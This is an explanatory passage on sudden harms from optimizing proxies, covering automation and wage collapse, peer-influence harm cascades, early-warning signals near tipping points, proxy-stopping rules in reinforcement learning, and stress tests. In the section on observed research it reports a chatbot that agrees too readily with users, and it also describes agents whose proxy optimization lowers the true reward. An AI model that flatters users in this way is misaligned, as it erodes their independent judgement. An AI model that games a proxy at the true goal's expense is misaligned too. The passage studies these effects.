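In Korinek and Suh's model, if automation advances by one percentage point a year, wages rise for 82 years and then lose 85% of their value in the next nine. Measured from the peak, the loss has a rise time of about 5.4 years, shorter than that of the logistic damage function with k = 0.5. Korinek and Suh derive this collapse from the bottleneck shifting from labour to capital, rather than assuming a steep curve.

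However, the size and speed of the collapse depend on the values chosen for the model. Another example uses equal amounts of capital and labour and weaker complementarity (an elasticity of 0.5). In that case, wages peak when 29% of tasks are automated and then fall by only 31%, and the loss has a rise time of about 13 years. A severe collapse in this model requires plentiful capital and strong complementarity.

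Both examples hold the amount of capital fixed. But automation makes capital more profitable, so people invest more, and the extra capital makes labour scarce again. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) describes this as a race between automation and capital accumulation, in which wages can fall even if full automation never happens.

Korinek and Suh simulated this race, starting with 61% of tasks automated:

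- **Full automation after 20 years.** The automated share rises at a constant rate. Wages grow slightly at first and then collapse before automation is complete.
- **Full automation after 5 years.** Wages collapse after about three years.
- **A burst of automation that leaves many difficult tasks.** Wages collapse but start growing again around year 9, once enough capital has accumulated.
- **Business as usual.** The share of tasks that only people can do shrinks by 1% a year, and wages keep rising.

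When some tasks always remain for people, the outcome depends on the speed of automation. With Korinek and Suh's parameter values, wages grow in the long run if the share of tasks left for people shrinks by less than 18% a year, and eventually collapse if it shrinks faster. If it shrinks by 1% a year, wages grow by about 2% a year. The model has a threshold in the speed of automation as well as in its level.

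A fixed supply of land or minerals makes the outlook worse because it limits how much useful capital people can accumulate. When Korinek and Suh added such a limit to the business-as-usual run, wages peaked after about 10 years, and labour stopped being scarce after 25.

A collapse in wages doesn't necessarily reduce welfare. Output in the table rises from 1 to 11, and in the model a single representative household supplies the labour and owns all the capital, so it is richer than ever when wages collapse. The collapse harms people who live from their work and own little capital, unless savings or public transfers make up for their lost wages.

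The model is useful for Kulveit and colleagues' argument because it shows that an economy can depend more and more on workers and then quickly stop depending on them. Someone who used wages to judge how well people could defend their interests would be most reassured just before the collapse.

### When harmful behaviour spreads through an institution

*Institutional Harm Through Threshold Cascades* (Harris and Topaz, 2026) models how people who aren't inclined to harm others can end up doing so together. The model covers institutions in general, not only those that use AI. Each member has a tipping point, the amount of pressure from colleagues that would push that person into harmful conduct such as fraudulent reporting. Rules and hierarchy add some pressure, but not enough on their own to push anyone past that point. In the model, people who start the harmful conduct never stop.

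The model has a simple condition for when harm spreads from a very small start. Let α be the strength of peer influence and f the density of people whose tipping point is close to zero. If a small share h of members begins to do harm, everyone else feels additional pressure of αh. The share of members whose tipping points lie within that range is about f × αh. Each round of influence therefore multiplies the number of new participants by about

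λ = α × f

If λ is below 1, each round adds fewer people than the last and the harm dies out. If it is above 1, each round adds more, so even a tiny disturbance grows and the harm-free state is unstable. Epidemiologists use the same reasoning when they ask whether each infected person infects more than one other.

Suppose tipping points are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so f = 1 and λ = α, and a shock first pushes 1% of members into harmful conduct.

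| Strength of peer influence, α | Share of members who eventually take part |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2% |
| 0.9 | 9% |
| 0.95 | 17% |
| 0.99 | 50% |
| 1 or more | 100% |

If α rises steadily from 0 to 1 over 100 years, the share who eventually take part has a rise time of about nine years. A metric could raise α by making people depend more on their colleagues' results. It could also raise f, since pressure to meet a target might bring more people close to their tipping points.

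As with a fold, crossing the threshold doesn't guarantee a fast collapse. With α = 1.1, the harm takes 26 rounds of influence to reach everyone, compared with six rounds for α = 2. A round has no fixed length in the model, so it could last a day or a year.

The condition also covers only small disturbances. An institution with λ below 1 can still fail after a large shock, depending on how tipping points are distributed. Harris and Topaz show why the distribution matters with two groups of ten people. Each person joins in after seeing a certain number of others participate, and that number averages 4.5 in both groups. In the first group, the numbers run from 0 to 9, so each new participant triggers the next and all ten join. In the second group, five people need 0 and five need 9, so only the five who need 0 join.

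Harris and Topaz assume that people also coordinate useful work through peer influence, so institutions can't simply reduce it to remove the danger. Their threshold follows mathematically from their assumptions about peer influence, but we would need data on real institutions to know how close any of them are to it.

The research group EleutherAI reached a contrary result in its 2026 model of human control over advanced AI, in which failure is generally smooth but not necessarily slow.

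### What researchers have observed so far

Studies of people who use AI cover much shorter periods and much milder effects than these scenarios. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) review some of these studies in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, and argue that safety researchers pay too much attention to vivid catastrophes and single bad outputs, and too little to harm that builds up through everyday use. For example, a chatbot might agree with a user's view of a quarrel in every conversation. Each reply could be acceptable, but together they might make it harder for the user to consider other views.

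Research on social media supports parts of this mechanism. One study found that people who received positive feedback for expressing moral outrage expressed more of it later. Another found that the link between social media use and well-being was positive for some adolescents, negative for others, and weak or absent for the rest, so an average can hide harm to some users. Li and colleagues use these findings as a guide to what researchers should measure in AI use, not as proof that chatbots have the same effects.

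The evidence on chatbots is mixed. In a three-week study, repeated conversations with a chatbot that agreed too readily affected how people sought advice and how satisfied they were with real-world social interactions. A four-week randomised study assigned people different ways of talking to a chatbot and found no significant effect on the outcomes it measured. People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, but they may have been lonelier to begin with. Another study found that AI companions briefly reduced loneliness.

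None of these results shows a threshold, and the studies were probably too short to show one. If people's independent judgement works like a buffer, a few weeks of use might weaken it without any visible harm. Li and colleagues point out that accumulating harm is hard to detect. Because this difficulty is not evidence that the harm is either present or absent, they recommend that researchers specify in advance what would count as an adverse outcome and then follow people over time.

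Even long studies of individual users would test only part of the scenarios. Christiano, like Kulveit and colleagues, worries mainly that companies and governments may stop responding to people. Researchers would have to study those institutions directly to measure this.

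## Can the sudden phase be seen in advance?

The obvious way for people to prevent sudden harm is to pursue the best proxy they can find until welfare starts to fall, then stop and look for a better one. Neth calls this strategy "chill optimization". It doesn't require people to measure welfare precisely, as long as they can tell whether it is rising or falling.

Neth admits that even this can be difficult. The effects of pursuing a proxy may be delayed, and when welfare falls, the cause may be something else, such as a natural disaster. Laws or institutions may also keep people pursuing a proxy they know is failing.

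### What happens if people wait for harm

How much harm waiting causes depends on the damage function. Suppose the gap widens by one point a year, people notice the harm once it reaches 5% of what it would be at a gap of 100 points, and they then need five years to stop the gap from widening.

| Damage function | Year people notice | Harm when the gap stops widening |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 5 | 10% |
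| Quadratic | 22.4 | 7.5% |
| Logistic, k = 0.5 | 54.1 | 39% |
| Logistic, k = 2 | 58.5 | 99.9% |

Chill optimization works well for the first two functions because not much changes in five years. But on the steeper logistic curve, nearly all the harm happens before people can stop optimizing.

With a buffer, even an immediate response comes too late to prevent harm. In the original buffer example, if people stop the gap from widening as soon as anyone goes short, 6.3 units a year still go unmet. In the fishery where the catch rises by one unit a year, the catch shows no sign of trouble until the fish are gone.

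### A stopping rule that doesn't wait for harm

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Karwowski, Bai and colleagues propose a rule based on monitoring the proxy instead of welfare. They trained agents on imperfect proxies in small simulated worlds, such as grids with a goal in one corner. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments.

The stopping rule requires an estimate of θ, the largest angle that could separate the proxy from the true goal. An angle of zero means that the two rank all behaviours in the same order. The rule stops training when the proxy's gain per unit of change in behaviour falls below sin θ times the largest gain possible.

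If the agent's next step is at an angle φ to the direction that raises the proxy fastest, the proxy gains in proportion to cos φ. The direction that raises the true goal fastest could differ from the proxy's by up to θ, so the angle between it and the step could be as large as φ + θ. The step does harm if that angle exceeds 90°, which is possible when cos φ is less than sin θ.

The same geometry applies to the earlier example, where the proxy counts two of the four attributes and the angle between it and total welfare is 45°. If people start with 3 units of each measured attribute and 6.4 of each unmeasured one, their total welfare is 18.8, and the rule gives the following results.

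| Assumed angle θ | Each measured attribute | Each unmeasured attribute | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60° | 3.5 | 6.1 | 19.3 |
| 45° (correct) | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| 30° | 6.1 | 3.5 | 19.3 |
| 10° | 7.0 | 1.2 | 16.4 |

With the correct angle, the rule stops exactly at the peak. An angle that is too large stops progress early, and one that is much too small leaves people worse off than when they started.

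In the experiments, where Karwowski and colleagues knew the correct angle, the rule prevented every decline in true reward. But it also lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment, because it stops as soon as further optimization might reduce the reward for any goal within the angle θ. If the true angle is larger than θ, the result can be as bad as having no rule.

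A delay in harm doesn't directly affect this rule, because the rule doesn't use observed welfare. But it does require a value for θ, which Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating with the help of expert judgement about the true goal. If a buffer were still delaying the harm, experts who judged a proxy by the harm so far would choose too small an angle.

### Estimating the years left in a buffer

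People who depend on a buffer can measure how much of it remains. The simplest way to estimate the years left is to divide the remaining stock by the current net draw (the draw minus the refill). For the original example, this gives the following figures.

| Year | Stock | Net draw (units a year) | Estimated years left | Actual years left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 99.6 | 0.4 | 249 | 29.6 |
| 20 | 90 | 2 | 45 | 21.6 |
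| 30 | 60 | 4 | 15 | 11.6 |
| 40 | 10 | 6 | 1.7 | 1.6 |

The estimate is too high because it assumes the net draw will stay the same. The error is largest at the beginning, when people have the most time to act.

A better estimate projects the growth of the draw. If the stock is S, the net draw is n and the draw grows by g each year, the buffer runs out after x years, where nx + gx²/2 = S. Solving for x gives

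x = (√(n² + 2gS) − n)/g

In year 20 this is (√(4 + 36) − 2)/0.2, or 21.6 years, which is correct.

The projection depends on measuring the stock accurately. Later data lowered one estimate of the northern cod stock by Canadian scientists by about 40%. If people made the same mistake about the buffer in year 20, a buffer measured at 90 units would really hold 54, and it would run out 15 years later instead of 22.

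People also need time to reduce the draw. If they can cut it by c units each year, they use up another n²/(2c) units before the stock stops shrinking, so they have to start while at least that much is left. If they can cut the draw only as fast as it grew, by 0.2 units a year, they have to start by year 32.4, when half the stock is left and nobody will go short for another nine years. If they can cut it twice as fast, they can wait until year 35.8, when a third of the stock is left.

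This method works only if people have identified the stock and can measure it. They can do this for an aquifer, but not for the resilience in Kasirzadeh's account of AI, because it has no unit of measurement.

### Why recovery slows down near a fold

A population that is approaching a fold recovers more and more slowly from small disturbances. Researchers call this critical slowing down. In the fishery model with a fixed catch h, a small deviation from the long-run stock shrinks at a yearly rate of

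α = 0.4 × √(1 − h/100)

This recovery rate reaches zero at a catch of 100, where the stable stock disappears.

Nobody has to disturb the fish on purpose to measure α, because the weather and other chance events do so every year. Du Plessis, Volodina and colleagues (2026), in *From trends to optimized forecasts*, review how to estimate the recovery rate from ordinary records. If y is the stock's deviation from its long-run level, then

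next year's y = φ × this year's y + a random shock

where φ = e^(−α). The number φ is also the correlation between one year's deviation and the next. As α falls, φ approaches 1. The variance of the deviations is proportional to 1/α, so it grows as new shocks arrive before the stock has recovered from the old ones.

| Catch | Recovery rate α (per year) | Years to recover halfway | Year-to-year correlation | Variance compared with a catch of 50 |
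|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.28 | 2.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 75 | 0.20 | 3.5 | 0.82 | 1.4 |
| 90 | 0.13 | 5.5 | 0.88 | 2.2 |
| 99 | 0.04 | 17 | 0.96 | 7.1 |

These signals can be used without knowing where the fold is. But most of the change comes late, and yearly data are too sparse to reveal the early part. With 20 years of data, an estimated correlation of 0.75 has a standard error of about 0.15, so an apparent rise from 0.75 to 0.88 could easily be due to chance.

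The signals are also weaker if the load grows quickly. In the example where the catch rises by one unit a year, the stock lags behind its long-run level, so the recovery rate is still 0.11 when the catch reaches 100, which corresponds to a correlation of only 0.90. The recovery rate doesn't reach zero until year 114. Much of the warning therefore comes after the catch has passed the fold, though an immediate cut to below 100 in year 114 would still save the fish.

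Du Plessis and colleagues list four conditions for the standard method. The system has to approach the loss of a stable state slowly, random shocks have to be small and simple, researchers need enough good data, and the load has to follow a consistent trend. They add that it is often unclear how to check whether a real system meets these conditions.

### Sudden harm without slowing down

A plain step in the damage function gives no such signal. Harm depends only on the present gap, so there is no recovery to slow down. Below the step, harm is zero, so there are no fluctuations to measure.

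An emptying buffer has no stable level to return to. If an accident destroys one unit, whether in year 15 or year 35, the stock stays one unit lower than it would otherwise have been. Fluctuations in the stock therefore don't change as the buffer runs out. Before year 10, while the buffer is still full, recovery from a loss does slow. Replacing a lost unit takes about half a year at the start and more than a year by year 5. This could warn people that depletion is about to begin, but no further signal follows in the 32 years before anyone goes short.

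Slowing down can also occur without a sudden collapse. In the fishery with fixed effort, where the fleet takes a share f of the fish each year, the recovery rate is 0.4 − f. It falls steadily to zero as f approaches 0.4, but the long-run stock declines in a straight line and never jumps. Someone who saw only the slower recovery couldn't tell this decline from an approaching fold.

### Tests on a lake and on beehives

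Carpenter, Cole and colleagues (2011), in *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts*, tested the signals by changing the food web of a whole lake. At the start, the lake had many small fish that eat plankton and only 39 adult largemouth bass, which eat small fish. The team added 12 bass in July 2008 and another 30 in the summer of 2009. The bass bred, and the small fish declined. The team compared the lake with a nearby one that already had many bass, to rule out the weather as a cause.

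The researchers measured chlorophyll, the green pigment in algae, and calculated the signals each day from the previous 28 days of data. In July 2009, the recovery rate in the altered lake dropped close to zero, and for much of that year the variance was far higher than in the other lake. The change was complete by about mid-August 2010, when the two lakes had similar numbers of small fish and similar amounts of plankton, so the warning came more than a year earlier.

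This is strong evidence that the signals can appear outside a laboratory, but the lead time is less useful than it sounds because Carpenter and colleagues measured it to the end of the transition. The food web was already changing when the signals appeared, and the researchers didn't test whether anyone could still have reversed the change.

They also describe their conditions as ideal. They changed the lake slowly, sampled it often and had a second lake for comparison. In University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Scientists detect early warning signal for ecosystem collapse*, Carpenter cautions that the method needs intense, continuous monitoring, which may not be practical for every threatened ecosystem.

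Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues (2026) had less encouraging results for honey bees. In *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings*, they asked whether temperature sensors could identify colonies at risk of collapse. In standard models, a colony recovers more slowly as more of its foragers die, although its size shrinks to zero without a jump, as in the fishery with fixed effort. In simulations, all the warning signals reached statistical significance with 10,000 days (more than 27 years) of data, but beekeepers rarely have records that long.

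In real hives, the expected trends appeared, but they barely distinguished colonies that later collapsed from those that survived. A falling average temperature predicted collapse slightly better, but still only modestly. Proverbio and colleagues conclude that a signal can exist without being useful for prediction. Their result also suggests trying simple measures, such as an average, before more elaborate ones.

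### Why past collapses can mislead

Comparing collapsed colonies with survivors avoids the common mistake of testing warning signals only on historical records of systems known to have collapsed. *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (Boettiger and Hastings, 2012) showed how this can make the signals look better than they are.

In one study, researchers simulated populations that tend to recover from small losses but die out if they fall below a critical size. Conditions never changed, so no fold was approaching for the warning signals, rising variance and correlation, to detect. By chance, 266 of the populations still collapsed. Before collapsing, these populations were more likely to show the warning signals than populations picked at random.

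A population that collapses by chance has to suffer many losses in a row, which look like a high correlation and raise the variance. A researcher looking back would count this as a successful warning, even though the population had been likely to recover until shortly before it collapsed.

Boettiger and Hastings also fitted a model of an approaching fold to each of the 266 records, and none showed a significant trend towards one. This method was more reliable here because it tests for a more specific pattern, though they warn that the bias may still affect it. Experiments with replicates avoid the bias. A follow-up, *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions* (2013), adds that a collapse caused by chance alone has to happen quickly, so any warning is equally brief.

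The general mistake is to confuse the chance of a signal before a collapse with the chance of a collapse after a signal. Suppose 5% of systems collapse within ten years, and a signal appears beforehand in 80% of those that collapse but also in 20% of those that survive. Out of 1,000 systems, 40 would show the signal and collapse, and 190 would show it and survive, so a collapse would follow only about 17% of the signals.

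Such a signal can still be worth acting on. At these odds, a precaution that always prevents the collapse is worthwhile if the collapse would do at least six times as much harm as the precaution. Du Plessis and colleagues argue that designers should judge a warning system by these harms and benefits, and over a fixed period. A warning that something will eventually collapse can never be proved wrong, so nobody can measure its accuracy.

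### Predicting the date of a collapse

Some researchers also extrapolate the signals to predict when a system will tip, meaning shift abruptly to another state. In *Uncertainties too large to predict tipping times of major Earth system components*, Ben-Yami, Morr and colleagues (2024) tested three such methods on 10,000 simulated records from a system that cannot tip, so any predicted date would be wrong.

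| Method | Share of records given a false date |
|---|---|
| Extrapolating the correlation | about three quarters |
| Extrapolating the recovery rate, allowing for changing noise | about half |
| Fitting a model of a fold | all |

The fitted model always gave a date because it assumes that a fold exists. The second method did as well as one could expect from an extrapolation. When stability isn't changing, random noise makes the estimated trend point upwards about half the time, and the method extends the trend even if it isn't statistically significant. A significance test would have removed most of these false alarms.

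The choice of data can matter as much as the method. An earlier study fitted a fold model to sea surface temperatures and predicted that the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation, a system of currents that carries warm water north, would tip around the middle of this century. When Ben-Yami and colleagues applied the same method to a different temperature dataset, the predicted date moved to the 3000s. With another measure of the circulation, it moved beyond 4700. Accounting for uncertainty in the observations gave a range from 2050 to never.

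Ben-Yami and colleagues consider evidence that the circulation has become less stable much more robust than any predicted date, because it requires fewer assumptions. Estimates of how many years a buffer will last are more reliable than these dates, since the buffer is certain to run out if the draw stays above the refill. Both kinds of prediction still depend on the load continuing to follow its past trend.

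### Stress tests

A stress test examines how a system would respond to a larger load before that load arrives. Bank supervisors, for example, estimate whether a bank's capital would cover its losses in a hypothetical recession, and they can do this while the bank is still profitable.

When the damage function is steep, people can look for the sudden phase by testing a small part of the real system. Suppose harm in every community follows the logistic function with k = 0.5, and the gap has reached 50. Harm is then below 1% of its final level everywhere. Raising the gap to 60 in one community would give the others ten years' notice, but it would increase harm in that community to 50% of its final level.

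Researchers can also measure a fish stock's recovery rate by deliberately disturbing it slightly, rather than waiting for the weather to disturb it. The disturbance has to be small, because near the fold a larger one could itself cause the collapse.

Testing a buffer in this way can be both uninformative and harmful. Suppose people in the original example double the draw from year 30 to year 35. The system appears to pass because nobody goes short, but the test leaves 5 units in the buffer instead of 37.5, so the buffer runs out in year 36 instead of year 41.6. Calculating from the measured stock would have been safer and more informative.

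Testing one community at a time also misses contagion. In the earlier example, where each failure adds to the load on the rest, communities tested separately could cope with a gap of 60 on average. But if the extra load reaches 30 points when all communities fail, the cascade begins at a gap of about 46.

Finally, a stress test covers only the scenarios its designers choose. In the forest with six firebreaks, a test based on the usual pattern of sparks would favour putting five of them in the west. Only a test with the pattern reversed would reveal the weakness of that plan.
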